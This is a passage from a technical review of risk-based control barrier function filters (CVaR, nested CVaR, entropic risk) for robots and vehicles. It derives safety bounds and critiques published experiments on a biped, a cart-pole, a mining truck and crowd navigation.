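At β = 0.0005 and t = 100, the machine is outside the safe set at step 100 with probability at most 4.9 per cent. This is the same number as in the bound for a whole run, but it covers only step 100, and the machine could have left the safe set and returned before then. Risk-safety alone does little to limit the probability of such excursions, because the bounds for steps 1 to 100 add up to about 2.5, and a probability is never more than 1. The stronger statement about the whole run comes from the barrier condition at the safe states, and its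 proof does not use nested risk.

Nested risk also depends on how deep the violations are and what happens after them. Converting it into a probability loses this information.

### Nested CVaR and the CVaR of the final value

One could apply CVaR once to the distribution of h(x_t) instead of nesting it. If the result is non-negative, the probability of being unsafe at time t is below β no matter how large t is, which is a much easier guarantee to explain. Nesting can make the measure either more or less cautious, and two small trees show why. In each tree, the first step leads to one of two equally likely branches, the second step determines the final barrier value, and β = 0.5.

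| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch | −1 with chance 0.5, otherwise 0 | −2 with chance 0.25, otherwise 0 |
| Right branch | always 0 | −1 with chance 0.75, otherwise 0 |
| CVaR within the left branch | −1 | −1 |
| CVaR within the right branch | 0 | −1 |
| Nested CVaR | −1 | −1 |
| CVaR of the final value | −0.5 | −1.25 |

In tree 1, nested CVaR takes the worse half of the left branch and then the worse of the two branches, so it covers only a quarter of all outcomes. The CVaR of the final value covers half of them, including some zeros.

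In tree 2, the nested measure must include half of each branch's outcomes. In the left branch this mixes the −2 with an equal share of zeros, and in the right branch it leaves out a third of the bad outcomes. The bad outcomes from both branches together make up exactly half of the probability, so the CVaR of the final value can include all of them and is more cautious here.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) concluded in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that, in general, applying a measure repeatedly does not consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk compared with applying it once. Managers had told them that they expected the repeated version to be too conservative, but tree 2 is a counterexample. They also found that replacing CVaR with the mean at one of two steps gives a value that is never more severe than the CVaR of the final value, while using the worst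 case at the last step gives one that is never less severe. The worst-case option would not suit a barrier filter, because risk-safety has to hold at every time t. Every step is the last step for some t, so the filter would have to plan for the worst case throughout.

Nested CVaR can be extremely cautious. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a decision-maker who uses it at β = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. This can happen if, for instance, the loss of 5 requires two bad outcomes in a row, each with probability 0.1. The overall probability of the loss is then 0.01, but the nested CVaR is −5, while a single CVaR of the final value is −0.5. The two approaches agree at β = 1 and in the limit as β approaches zero.

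A filter cannot enforce the single CVaR one step at a time. The way it ranks options can reverse as the run unfolds, as in the insurance example, and Iancu and colleagues note that this rules out dynamic programming, the usual way of breaking a long decision problem into stages. They concede that the nested value is hard to interpret and has no immediate relation to the original measure. For a barrier filter, the (1 − β)^K bound is probably the more useful number to report.

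### The entropic bound

Lederer and colleagues prove a bound for a whole run directly from their entropic condition, which requires the entropic risk of h(x⁺) to be at least αh(x) + ε at every safe state. Their argument uses the exponential form of Markov's inequality. For any random X, exp(−θX) is greater than 1 when X is negative and is positive otherwise, so

P(X < 0) ≤ E[exp(−θX)]

By the definition of entropic risk, the right side equals exp(−θρ(X)), where ρ(X) is the entropic risk of X. Taking X = h(x⁺) and using the condition gives

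P(h(x⁺) < 0) ≤ exp(−θ(αh(x) + ε))

At the first step the engineer knows h(x₀). Later, the proof can assume only that h is zero or more, so the bound becomes exp(−θε). Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe gives

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (1 − exp(−θ(αh(x₀) + ε))) × (1 − exp(−θε))^(K−1)

The quantity exp(−θε) plays the role that β plays for CVaR. To keep the probability of leaving below δ, it is enough that K exp(−θε) ≤ δ, or

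θε ≥ log(K/δ)

For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, θε must be about 7.6. A run ten times as long needs about 9.9.

EVaR is never below the entropic risk minus log(1/β)/θ, so an action that satisfies the entropic condition with ε = log(1/β)/θ also satisfies the EVaR barrier condition at level β. Using the entropic condition this way amounts to running an EVaR filter at β = δ/K with θ fixed in advance, and a poor choice of θ makes the filter stricter than necessary. On the slippery floor, the best choice for K = 100 and δ = 0.05 is θ = 39 per metre, which gives an ε of about 20 centimetres. The total deduction for noise and margin is then 39 centimetres, compared with 36 centimetres for CVaR at β = 0.0005. With θ = 10 per metre, it would be 81 centimetres.

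The scale of h limits the probability of staying safe that a given θ can guarantee. In one experiment, Lederer and colleagues set θ = 1 and the cost threshold in their barrier function to 5, so h is at most 5. No controller could meet the condition with ε = 7.6, because the entropic risk cannot exceed the largest possible h. Even ε = 5, which would require the cost to fall to zero after a single step, would guarantee only a 51 per cent chance of staying safe for 100 steps. They used ε = 0. They also estimated each expectation from only five samples, and a failure with probability 0.0005 would appear in about one set of five in 400.

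### The guarantees at published settings

In two studies of robots in simulated crowds, practice is far from these numbers. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lets the filter raise β, up to a cap of 0.5, when the filter would otherwise have no solution. The cap is higher when the filter adds an extra buffer around an obstacle. DiffCVaR (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains a controller through the filter, divides a total β of 0.5 among the three nearest obstacles. The table applies (1 − β)^K to a run of average length at β = 0.5.

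| | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Average successful run | 13.09 s, or 131 steps | 6.86 s, or 69 steps |
| Guaranteed probability of a safe run | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, for one obstacle | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Measured success rate | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| Measured collision rate | 5.8% | 2.6% |

Both guarantees are effectively zero. The 2026 paper also reports a second average duration for the same method, 14.42 seconds, which would make its guarantee even smaller. The paper's sharper bound for normal noise, with the risk level of 0.5 split equally among three obstacles, raises the guarantee for 69 steps to about two in ten million.

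The figure in the table is too optimistic for the 2025 filter, because the filter imposes a separate constraint for each obstacle, all at the same β. With five obstacles and β at the cap, the permitted probabilities of violating the individual constraints add up to 2.5, so the general bound does not guarantee any safety even for a single step.

The 2025 filter caps β at 0.5 and keeps it lower when it can. But even if β is 0.01 for 126 of the 131 steps and 0.5 for the other five, the product for one obstacle is still below 1 per cent. The engineer also learns which levels the filter used only after the run, while a guarantee has to be made before it. A fixed budget δ would solve this. If the levels used in a run, summed over steps and obstacles, can never exceed δ, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most δ, however the filter distributes them.

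The success rates measure how particular robots behaved in particular simulators, and they are good evidence about those conditions, within sampling error. The 5.8 per cent collision rate, for example, is 7 collisions in 120 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent. But the theorem does not guarantee these success rates. For it to guarantee DiffCVaR's collision-free rate of 97.4 per cent over 69 steps, β would have to be about 0.0004 per step, less than a thousandth of the 0.5 used. When a filter of the same form was paired with a separately trained controller in the same simulator, 35 per cent of runs had collisions, so most of DiffCVaR's safety must come from the learned controller and how it works with the filter.

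Lowering β alone would not close the gap. In the 2025 study, a filter with a fixed β of 0.01 and an ordinary distance barrier stayed feasible throughout in only about 1 per cent of runs.

### What else the bounds assume

Like the proof of risk-safety, these bounds require the correct noise distribution. Small errors are tolerable, since the violation probability per step is still at most 2β if no event is more than twice as likely in reality as in the model. This problem does not arise in either crowd study, because the 2025 study assumes normal position noise and the simulator in the 2026 study gives the filter the parameters of the obstacles' motion. A robot on a real pavement would have to estimate those parameters.

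Samples add another source of error because they may be unrepresentative. Mestres and colleagues allow a 1 per cent chance of this at each step, which reduces their confidence in the guarantee to 80 per cent over 20 steps and would reduce it to zero over 100. Their proof also seems to require either fresh samples at every step or a guarantee that covers all states at once. If the filter reuses one set of samples, the states it reaches depend on those samples, so a guarantee for each state separately no longer applies.

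The filter must also have a solution at every step. The 2025 study notes that there may be none even at the highest permitted β, although this did not happen in its main test. DiffCVaR, like Kishida's filter with a penalty, allows constraint violations so that it always returns an action, but the factor 1 − β is not justified at a step where it violates a constraint. DiffCVaR also constrains only the three nearest of 20 obstacles, but its proof adds up the risk from all 20.

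Finally, a robot moves between the moments at which the filter runs. Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the bound enforced at one sampling time lasts until the next. They justify this by limiting how fast H, the quantity their filter keeps non-negative, can change. If L is that limit and Δt the time step, H must start at LΔt or more with the required probability. Their filter requires only H ≥ 0, so when its constraints are just satisfied, there is no margin for the interval, however short. Shortening the interval also increases the number of steps. At β = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten seconds is 60 per cent with one-second steps and 0.6 per cent with 0.1-second steps, so an engineer who runs the filter more often has to reduce β in proportion to keep the same guarantee.

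## Tests on a walking robot, a cart-pole and road vehicles

At the risk levels engineers use, the theoretical bounds are too weak to predict how often a filter will fail, so evidence has to come from experiments. Three papers tested risk-based filters in simulation on a two-legged robot, a cart with a hinged pole and a heavy truck.

### A two-legged robot in front of a wall

Ahmadi and colleagues simulated Cassie, a walking robot with no motors to control how its feet press on the ground. It controls its body mainly by choosing where to put each foot. The filter runs once per walking step, and its action u is the length of that step. The state is the position c of the robot's centre of mass, its position p relative to the foot on the ground, and the speed v.

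No formula gives the next state of the full robot, so the filter uses a simpler model, a point mass that moves at constant height z on a massless leg. Gravity accelerates the mass away from the foot at a rate of (g/z)p. Let T be the duration of a step and ω = √(g/z). Leaving out the short phase with both feet on the ground, the model gives

p⁺ = (p − u) cosh ωT + (v/ω) sinh ωT

c⁺ = c + u + p⁺ − p

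Both are linear in the state and the action, and so is the next speed. A longer step slows the robot, because the body starts further behind the new foot and gravity pulls it back. For example, with z = 0.9 metres and T = 0.35 seconds, each extra centimetre of step length leaves the body about 0.75 centimetres further back at the end of the step.

The model had worked well without CVaR. In *Global Position Control on Underactuated Bipedal Robots*, Xiong, Reher and Ames (2020) used it to plan Cassie's steps in simulation and in a proof-of-concept experiment. In *3D Underactuated Bipedal Walking via H-LIP based Gait Synthesis and Stepping Stabilization*, Xiong and Ames (2021) then evaluated the stepping controller more fully on the physical robot.

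The disturbance w is the difference between the robot's actual next state and the model's prediction. The filter represents w with the equally likely random points described earlier. But w, as defined, is determined by the robot's full state and motor torques, so it is not random in the usual sense. The theorem assumes independent errors, but if the model errs in one direction when the robot brakes, it will probably do so on every braking step.

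In the main test a wall stands 1 metre ahead, so h = 1 − c. The nominal controller does not account for the wall and keeps the robot walking forwards. Ahmadi and colleagues tested it without a filter and with two different filters, one at β = 0.999, which makes the risk measure nearly equal to the mean, and one at β = 0.1. Without a filter the robot walked into the wall. With the mean-based filter it stopped at the wall but went slightly past the limit. Only the filter with β = 0.1 kept it within the limit.

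The mean-based filter's failure is expected, because the nominal controller always pushes forwards. The filter therefore always allows the largest permitted advance, and h settles around zero. If the errors are symmetric, h is negative about half of the time. The CVaR filter first subtracts a margin, which is the same at every step because the error is added to the position. If the forward errors are spread evenly between −a and a, the margin is 0.9a at β = 0.1, compared with a for the worst case. The test therefore shows that a margin helps, but a similar margin chosen any other way would also have passed.

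Two further tests used β = 0.5, with no other filter for comparison. In one, a slanted wall crosses the robot's path, and the barrier function is

h = c_y − 0.5(c_x − 2)

where c_x and c_y are the forward and sideways positions. From 2 metres onwards, the robot has to move half a metre sideways for every metre forwards. It did so while keeping its forward gait. In the other, the nominal path weaves from side to side between walls at c_y = −2 and c_y = 0, and h is the smaller of the two distances. The robot avoided both walls.

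In all three tests, h measures the position of the centre of mass, so a foot or a knee can cross the wall while h is still positive. This matters because the robot brakes by putting its foot further forward. The barrier function also leaves out speed, so the robot can satisfy the condition now but be moving too fast for any permitted step length to satisfy it on the next step.

The filter was also too slow for a physical robot, because a walking step lasts less than a second and the difference-of-convex program could take up to 10 seconds. For the straight wall, the corrected condition is a single linear inequality.

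### A cart with a pole

Singletary and colleagues chose a nonlinear system, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The state is the cart's position p, the pole's angle, and the speeds of both. The action is the horizontal force on the cart. The swinging pole pulls on the cart with a force that depends on the pole's angle and angular speed, so the cart's acceleration is a nonlinear function of the state.

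Normally distributed noise disturbs all four parts of the state at every step, with standard deviations of 0.05 for position and angle and 0.2 for the two speeds. The filter has the exact noise distribution, so the test involves no error in the noise model.

The cart must not pass p = 0, and the barrier function is the one described earlier, which is positive while the cart has room to brake:

h = −2a_max p − v² sgn(v)

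Here v is the cart's speed and a_max its largest acceleration. The function does not contain the pole's angle, so the filter may let the pole fall. The function is also positive for a cart that has passed the limit but is returning fast enough. With a_max = 1, a cart that is 10 centimetres past the limit and moving back at 0.5 metres per second has h = 0.05 and counts as safe.

To test a candidate force, the filter computes the next state for every disturbance on its list, evaluates h at each one and takes the CVaR of the results. The amount by which noise lowers the CVaR depends on the action, unlike in the wall test, because h contains the square of the speed. With a_max = 1 and β = 0.01, the noise has the same effect on the CVaR as moving the cart about 20 centimetres closer to the limit if the planned next speed is zero, and about 70 centimetres closer if it is 1 metre per second towards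 the limit. Braking therefore reduces the effect of the noise as well as shortening the stopping distance.

Singletary and colleagues compared the nominal controller with filters at β = 1, which uses the mean, and β = 0.01. The cart went well past the limit without a filter, crossed it frequently with β = 1, and stayed safe throughout with β = 0.01. They repeated the comparison using the finite-time condition, with the cart starting outside the safe set.

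At 0.7 milliseconds per solution, the filter could run about 1,400 times a second.

The two levels tested, the mean and the worst 1 per cent, are at opposite ends of the scale. The results do not show how quickly crossings become rarer as β falls, or how much less of the track the cart can use, and a level of 0.1 might have been sufficient.

### A mining truck on slippery roads

In *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, Liao and Yang (2026) applied CVaR to a 45-tonne truck with six driven wheels. They simulated the truck in TruckSim, a commercial vehicle simulator, but the filter used a much simpler model that treated the left and right wheels of each axle as one. The filter ran every 50 milliseconds and adjusted the steering angle and the torque on each wheel.

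The main danger is a skid. Its usual measure is the sideslip angle s, the angle between the direction in which the truck points and the direction in which it moves. The barrier function is

h = w²s_max² − s²

with s_max = 8.6 degrees. The factor w rises slightly with the load on the wheels and equals 1 at the nominal load.

Like DiffCVaR, the filter limits the rate at which h falls:

CVaR_β(dh/dt + kh) ≥ 0

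where k is a positive constant. The main source of randomness is the sensors, because the truck's instruments measure its motion with some error. Liao and Yang approximate the resulting distribution of dh/dt + kh as normal. At β = 0.05, the condition becomes

mean of dh/dt + kh ≥ 2.06σ(u)

Here the standard deviation σ(u) depends on the action. The mean is affine in the action and σ(u) is a norm, so this is a second-order cone constraint, which is convex. Liao and Yang call it non-convex. Their appendix contrasts a "non-convex" set, where f(u) ≥ ‖g(u)‖, with a convex one, where ‖g(u)‖ ≤ f(u), but these are the same inequality. So they solve the problem in up to ten rounds of approximation per control step, when one cone program would be enough.

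The complete program in the paper also adds the tail term instead of subtracting it. With this sign, the constraint really is non-convex, and more noise makes it easier to satisfy.

#### Learning the noise while driving

The filter does not assume a fixed noise level. At each step it predicts the next measurement of sideslip angle, yaw rate (how fast the truck turns about its vertical axis) and lateral acceleration. Let e be the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The filter stores a 3 × 3 matrix Ψ and a count ν, and updates them as follows:

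Ψ ← 0.99Ψ + eeᵀ and ν ← 0.99ν + 1

It then estimates the noise covariance as Ψ/(ν − 4). Apart from a small correction to e that the formula above leaves out, this is a Bayesian update with an inverse-Wishart prior, a standard choice for an unknown covariance. The factor 0.99 gives older data less weight, so the estimate reflects roughly the last 100 steps, or five seconds. Because e also includes the model's errors, a change in road friction raises the estimate even if the filter does not identify the friction.

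The estimate is too high even when the model is perfect. Each e contains the errors of both the new measurement and the old one used for the prediction, so its variance is about twice that of a single measurement. Liao and Yang drop one of the two terms as negligible when the truck's state changes little within a step, but the terms are then almost equal. The filter therefore deducts about 2.9 true standard deviations instead of 2.06. This overestimate makes the filter safer than intended. With normal noise, it lowers the probability of violating the condition from 2 per cent per step to about 0.2 per cent.

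#### Results with and without the tail term

The first test was a standard double lane change at up to 54 km/h on a road with irregularly varying friction. In the second, the truck followed a winding, low-friction road at up to 72 km/h. Liao and Yang compared four controllers: one with no filter, one with an ordinary barrier filter that ignores noise, one with a filter that assumes a worst-case estimation error, and one with the CVaR filter. On the winding road they also removed parts of the CVaR filter one at a time. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the intended path.

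| Road and filter | Peak sideslip | Distance from path | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, no filter | 64.0° | 29.74 m | 0% |
| Lane change, ordinary | 20.5° | 2.28 m | 45% |
| Lane change, worst-case | 18.2° | 19.42 m | 52% |
| Lane change, CVaR | 1.1° | 1.12 m | 52% |
| Winding road, no filter | 39.8° | 58.07 m | 0% |
| Winding road, ordinary | 3.80° | 1.57 m | 60% |
| Winding road, worst-case | 3.78° | 0.93 m | 86% |
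| Winding road, CVaR | 2.15° | 1.21 m | 71% |
| Winding road, CVaR filter without tail term | 2.41° | 1.87 m | 80% |
| Winding road, CVaR filter with fixed noise estimate | 1.85° | 86.80 m | 100% |

In the lane-change test, only the CVaR filter kept the sideslip below 8.6 degrees. Liao and Yang did not repeat the test without the tail term, so it is unknown how much CVaR contributed to this result.

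On the winding road, every filter stayed well within the sideslip limit. Removing the tail term raised the peak sideslip by 0.26 degrees and increased the distance from the path by about half. The ordinary filter's peak was 1.39 degrees higher than that of the version without the tail term, although Liao and Yang print the same constraint for both. Something other than CVaR must therefore explain most of the gap between the ordinary filter and the full one.

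The CVaR filter may have reduced the sideslip partly by following the road less closely. At 72 km/h, the bends require a lateral acceleration of up to 3.2 m/s², but the truck never exceeded 2.4 m/s², so it must have cut the curves or driven more slowly.

With a fixed noise estimate, the truck left the road in a nearly straight line. Its peak sideslip was still the lowest of all the runs on the winding road, because the barrier function doesn't account for staying on the road. Liao and Yang attribute the failure to an estimate that was too low, but one that was far too high fits the result better. A low estimate would shrink the deduction and make the filter behave more like the version without a tail term, which followed the road.

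That explanation assumes that the code subtracts the tail term, but the intervention rates suggest otherwise. They fall from 80 to 71 per cent when the filter includes the term, and to 69 per cent in a variant that adds uncertainty about the wheel loads. Subtracting more should make the filter intervene more in any given state, but the runs passed through different states, so the results do not show which sign the code used.

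Some of the claims in the text also conflict with the table. Liao and Yang write that the ordinary filter lost control on the winding road after the sideslip exceeded 12 degrees, but the peak sideslip in the table is 3.8 degrees. They also claim that their filter's tracking error was 34 to 53 per cent lower than the worst-case filter's, but in the table it was 94 per cent lower in the lane change and 30 per cent higher on the winding road.

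### Too few runs and no matched chance constraint

Each of the three papers gives one trajectory or one set of figures per controller and scenario, and none reports repeated runs. A single run without a violation is weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence it only rules out failure rates above 95 per cent. Ruling out rates above 5 per cent would take 59 consecutive runs without a violation. Simulated runs take little compute, so this would have been easy to do.

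The papers do not include a physical test of a CVaR filter either, but Mestres and colleagues tested their probability-based filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot had to cross a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a slippery ramp that slanted to one side. It consistently slid out of the safe set both without a filter and with a filter that ignored the disturbance. With the probabilistic filter, it succeeded in four out of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, but the experiment did expose the filter to slips that were not programmed.

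No test compares CVaR with a chance constraint tuned to the same violation rate. For the truck, such a comparison would be pointless because, as shown earlier, its CVaR constraint is equivalent to a chance constraint at about 0.02 under the normal approximation. The two constraints are also nearly equivalent for the robot in front of the straight wall, where both subtract a fixed margin. If the errors are uniformly distributed, CVaR at β = 0.1 corresponds to a chance constraint at 0.05.

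Of these systems, only the cart-pole could show a noticeable difference between the CVaR filter and a chance constraint, because squaring the speed gives the next barrier value a heavier tail when the cart is slow than when it is fast. A chance constraint that matches the CVaR filter at one speed would therefore not match it exactly at another. With normal noise, the difference would probably still be small. Giving the cart an occasional hard shove would be a better test, since CVaR responds to the force of the shove and a chance constraint responds mainly to how often shoves occur. If the cart crossed the limit equally often under both filters, it should cross it by less under the CVaR filter.

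## Adjusting the risk level in crowds

Lowering β strengthens the guarantee, but it also lowers CVaR, so fewer actions satisfy the barrier condition. In a crowd, this can leave the filter with no allowed action. Raising β allows more actions, including some that take the robot closer to people.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues measured both effects in a simulated area of 12 by 12 metres. Five obstacles moved through it, avoiding each other but ignoring the robot. The robot controlled its acceleration, up to 3 m/s² along each axis, and predicted each obstacle's next position with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres per axis. With an ordinary distance barrier, a fixed β of 0.01 succeeded in 1 of 120 configurations (0.8 per cent), while a fixed β of 0.99 succeeded in 69 (57.5 per cent).

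A run counted as a success only if the filter was feasible at every step and the robot reached its goal. The filter with β = 0.01 had no collisions, but this is weak evidence of safety because only one of its runs was feasible. It seems that only feasible runs could count as collisions, since the successes and collisions at both fixed levels add up to the number of feasible runs. At β = 0.99, 82 runs were feasible, and 13 of them ended in a collision.

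The filter runs out of actions so easily because the robot has little control over its next position. In a tenth of a second, its largest acceleration moves it by 1.5 centimetres along each axis. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, CVaR deducts roughly 13 centimetres of distance at β = 0.01 and 4 centimetres at β = 0.5. So a robot that is 5 centimetres too close for β = 0.01 has no action that satisfies the condition, although it may have many at β = 0.5.

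### Searching for the smallest workable level

At each step, the adaptive filter of Wang and colleagues tests a grid of risk levels β up to a cap of 0.5 and uses the smallest one that leaves at least one allowed action. In open space the lowest level works, and β rises only when obstacles are close. An action that meets the condition at one level also meets it at every higher level, so the method keeps only the guarantee for β = 0.5.

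They also enlarge the safety radius R when the robot and an obstacle approach each other. The barrier function becomes

h = ‖d‖² − R²(1 + Δ)

where d is their relative position. Δ is 1 for a head-on approach and 0 if the distance between them is constant or growing. In between, it is the cosine of the angle by which the approach deviates from head-on. A head-on approach multiplies the radius by √2, so 0.8 metres becomes 1.13. Wang and colleagues describe this as a response to fast approaches, but Δ depends only on direction. An obstacle that creeps towards the robot enlarges the radius as much as one that rushes at it.

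| Barrier and risk level | Feasible throughout | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radius, β = 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary radius, β = 0.99 | 68.3% | 57.5% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary radius, adaptive β | 100% | 85.9% | 13.3% |
| Enlarged radius, β = 0.01 | 68.9% | 68.1% | 0.7% |
| Enlarged radius, β = 0.99 | 79.3% | 74.1% | 5.2% |
| Enlarged radius, adaptive β | 100% | 91.7% | 5.8% |

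The full method had the highest success rate in the comparison. CrowdNav++, a learned navigation controller, came second with 83.3 per cent and collided in the rest of its runs. The percentages in the third, fourth and fifth rows fit 135 runs instead of the stated 120. The rows may therefore not cover the same configurations, so small differences between them mean little.

Much of the improvement comes from the larger radius. With β still at 0.01, this change alone raised the success rate from 0.8 to 68.1 per cent, with a single collision. Adapting β then made every run feasible, but the collision rate rose to about that of the filter with β = 0.99.

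The third row is surprising at first because the adaptive filter, which never goes above β = 0.5 with the ordinary radius, was feasible in every run, while the filter at 0.99 was feasible in only 68.3 per cent. Any action allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 0.99 in the same state, so the adaptive filter must have kept the robot out of states in which no action is allowed, presumably by turning earlier. Early caution can make the filter more feasible over a whole run, even though a low β makes it less feasible at a given moment.

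The extra margin at low β may also explain why the method worked better with noise than without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of flexibility without noise, when every β gives the same constraint. That explanation is less likely because noise hardly ever makes the condition looser than the noise-free one. CVaR is at most the mean, and noise raises the mean squared distance by only 0.005 m². A margin that shrinks when necessary might work just as well without a noise model.

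### Weak points of the adaptive filter

At the smallest workable β, the best available action only just meets the condition and usually every other action fails, so the nominal controller has almost no influence. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor is 0.6 metres from its limit, with α = 0.8, and cannot step backwards. The smallest workable level is about 0.28, at which it must stand still. At β = 0.5, which the cap permits, it could advance 4 centimetres. Searching a grid with steps of 0.1 would give 0.3 and allow 4 millimetres, so the nominal controller's influence depends on the grid spacing. Three of the 120 runs with the full method ended in neither success nor collision, perhaps because the robot moved too cautiously to reach its goal in time.

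Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues raise the cap on β above 0.5 when they enlarge the radius. They reason that the larger radius provides some margin, so a higher β with the larger radius is as safe as 0.5 with the ordinary one. Their calculation uses the translation property and treats the next value of Δ as a known constant, but Δ depends on the obstacle's next position, which is uncertain. The error is probably small in their simulation, because at a distance of 1.5 metres a sideways error of 5 centimetres changes Δ by at most about 0.03. But a real pedestrian who turns towards the robot can change Δ from 0 to 1.

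Only the risk levels above 0.5 are in doubt, since the enlarged radius doesn't depend on this assumption. The enlarged barrier value is never higher than the ordinary one, so by monotonicity, if the nested CVaR of the enlarged barrier is non-negative, the nested CVaR of the ordinary barrier is too.

If the filter is infeasible even at the cap, the search returns nothing. The method also may not work as well in denser crowds. In a 2026 retest with 20 obstacles and a different robot model, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 52.0 per cent for the adaptive filter and 54.6 per cent for a fixed-level CVaR filter.

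### Auxiliary variables and delayed inputs

A filter can relax the retention factor α instead of β. Liu and Belta (2025), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, multiply h by an auxiliary variable a, a positive number that the filter adjusts along with the action. Without noise, and for an action that affects h within one step, the condition becomes

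h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (a_t/a_{t+1}) αh(x_t)

When the filter raises a, a smaller share of h must remain. A separate barrier condition keeps a positive, so the required value never becomes negative in a safe state. The robot may approach the boundary faster but still may not cross it. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) similarly uses a multiplier between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the multiplier near 1 unless no action satisfies the full condition.

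When the next state is random, varying the share α can break risk-safety. Suppose β = 0.5, h is now 0, and the next value is 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, which gives a CVaR of 0. With a constant α = 0.8, the value after that must be at least 0.8 following the good outcome and at least −0.8 following the bad one, so the nested CVaR is still at least 0. If the filter cuts α to almost nothing after the good outcome, the values may be 0 and −0.8, which gives a nested CVaR of −0.4. Liu and Belta's proof divides by the auxiliary variable inside the risk measure, which is valid only if the variable is the same for every outcome. For such one-step actions, the probability bound for a whole run is unaffected because it does not depend on α.

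Liu and Belta mainly wanted to handle actions with a delayed effect. In their robot model, a force changes the speed at the next step and the position only at the step after that. The next distance to an obstacle is then the same for every action, so the one-step condition cannot help the filter choose. They therefore look at the surplus in the ordinary condition,

ψ(x_t) = h(x_{t+1}) − αh(x_t)

and treat ψ as a barrier function too. Leaving out the auxiliary variable, the new condition is ψ(x_{t+1}) ≥ αψ(x_t). With α = 0.6, which corresponds to their setting, this expands to

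h(x_{t+2}) ≥ 1.2h(x_{t+1}) − 0.36h(x_t)

The filter can influence h(x_{t+2}) through its choice of the current action. If h is 1 now and will be 0.8 at the next step, it must be at least 0.6 at the step after that.

With noise, both future values are random, and the filter applies CVaR to the difference between the two sides. The proof must then show that ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) whenever ρ(X − Y) ≥ 0. This follows from the diversification axiom, since ρ(X) ≥ ρ(X − Y) + ρ(Y). The one-step theorem did not need that axiom and also covered VaR, so CVaR has a theoretical advantage over VaR when inputs are delayed. Liu and Belta print the axiom with the inequality for costs, which is the reverse of the one this step requires.

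Liu and Belta tested the filter on one simulated robot that started half a metre from a round obstacle. The robot passed the obstacle safely with β = 0.1 but entered it at higher risk levels. Two comparison filters without the auxiliary variable became infeasible, so Liu and Belta widened those filters' input limits. The comparison filter that used CVaR then avoided the obstacle too. The auxiliary variable therefore helped with feasibility, at least in this case, but one obstacle and one plotted run per setting are weak evidence of how the filter would perform in crowds.

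### Slack variables

The usual way to make sure that a filter always returns an action is to add a slack variable s, the amount by which the action may miss the required value:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + λs² over the allowed actions u and s ≥ 0, subject to CVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) − s

The quadratic penalty, weighted by λ, discourages the use of slack. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, uses the same penalty. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), slack relaxes only the barrier constraints, not the input limits, because the motors cannot physically exceed those limits.

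*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that slack guarantees a solution, but not a safe one. How much safety is lost depends on how much slack the filter uses. If s is at most αh(x), the required value is still non-negative, so a robot in the safe set leaves it at the next step with probability below β. Slack this small only lets the robot use up its margin faster. On the boundary, where h is zero, any slack weakens the safety bound.

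If the slack s never exceeds a limit S, the nested guarantee still holds for a larger set, because the function h + S/(1 − α) satisfies the original barrier condition by the translation property. With α = 0.8 and a slack limit of 2 centimetres, the boundary of this larger set lies 10 centimetres beyond the real one.

A quadratic penalty also makes the filter use slack when the strict limit could be met. Suppose the nominal controller of the robot on the dry floor proposes a step of 0.5 metres when the limit is 0.3. With λ = 9, the filter returns 0.32 metres, using 2 centimetres of slack although a step of 0.3 was available. The penalty on a small amount of slack is close to zero, so the filter uses some whenever it has to correct the nominal action. A penalty proportional to s avoids this if its weight is large enough, at least 0.4 in this example. The engineer can also solve the strict problem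 first and allow slack only if it has no solution.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes its safety claims conditional on zero or bounded slack. It also reports how often the filter used slack, and how much, separately from the rate of safety violations. Separate reporting is useful because a run without a collision may still include many steps with no safety guarantee.

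### A risk budget for automated driving

Slack on one step may do no harm if the car has built up enough margin before it. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this idea into a budget. Their simulated car normally uses a filter that ignores noise and allows slack. A monitor tracks

r = dh/dt + κh

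where κ is a positive constant, and counts a step as bad if r is below a chosen margin. When too many recent steps are bad, the car switches to a stricter filter based on CVaR. In another version, it switches only if the solver also reports that it found no solution.

The main tests allow one bad step in any five. With κ = 1 and a filter that runs 50 times a second, r is at least 1 on a good step and can fall to −3.8 on a bad one. Starting from h = 0, four good steps add at least 7.7 centimetres of margin, and a bad fifth step can remove nearly all of it but cannot push h below zero. If the bad step comes first, h can drop to 7.5 centimetres below zero before it recovers. The proof covers only the end of the five-step window.

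The proof also assumes that r never falls below −3.8, but the normal filter does not limit slack. Chang and colleagues calculate r from measured positions, and in their hardest test a pedestrian's measured position could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. With errors that large, a budget of a few centimetres cannot guarantee much about the true distance.

The results for that test, with three pedestrians and 300 runs, are as follows. The distances are averages over successful runs.

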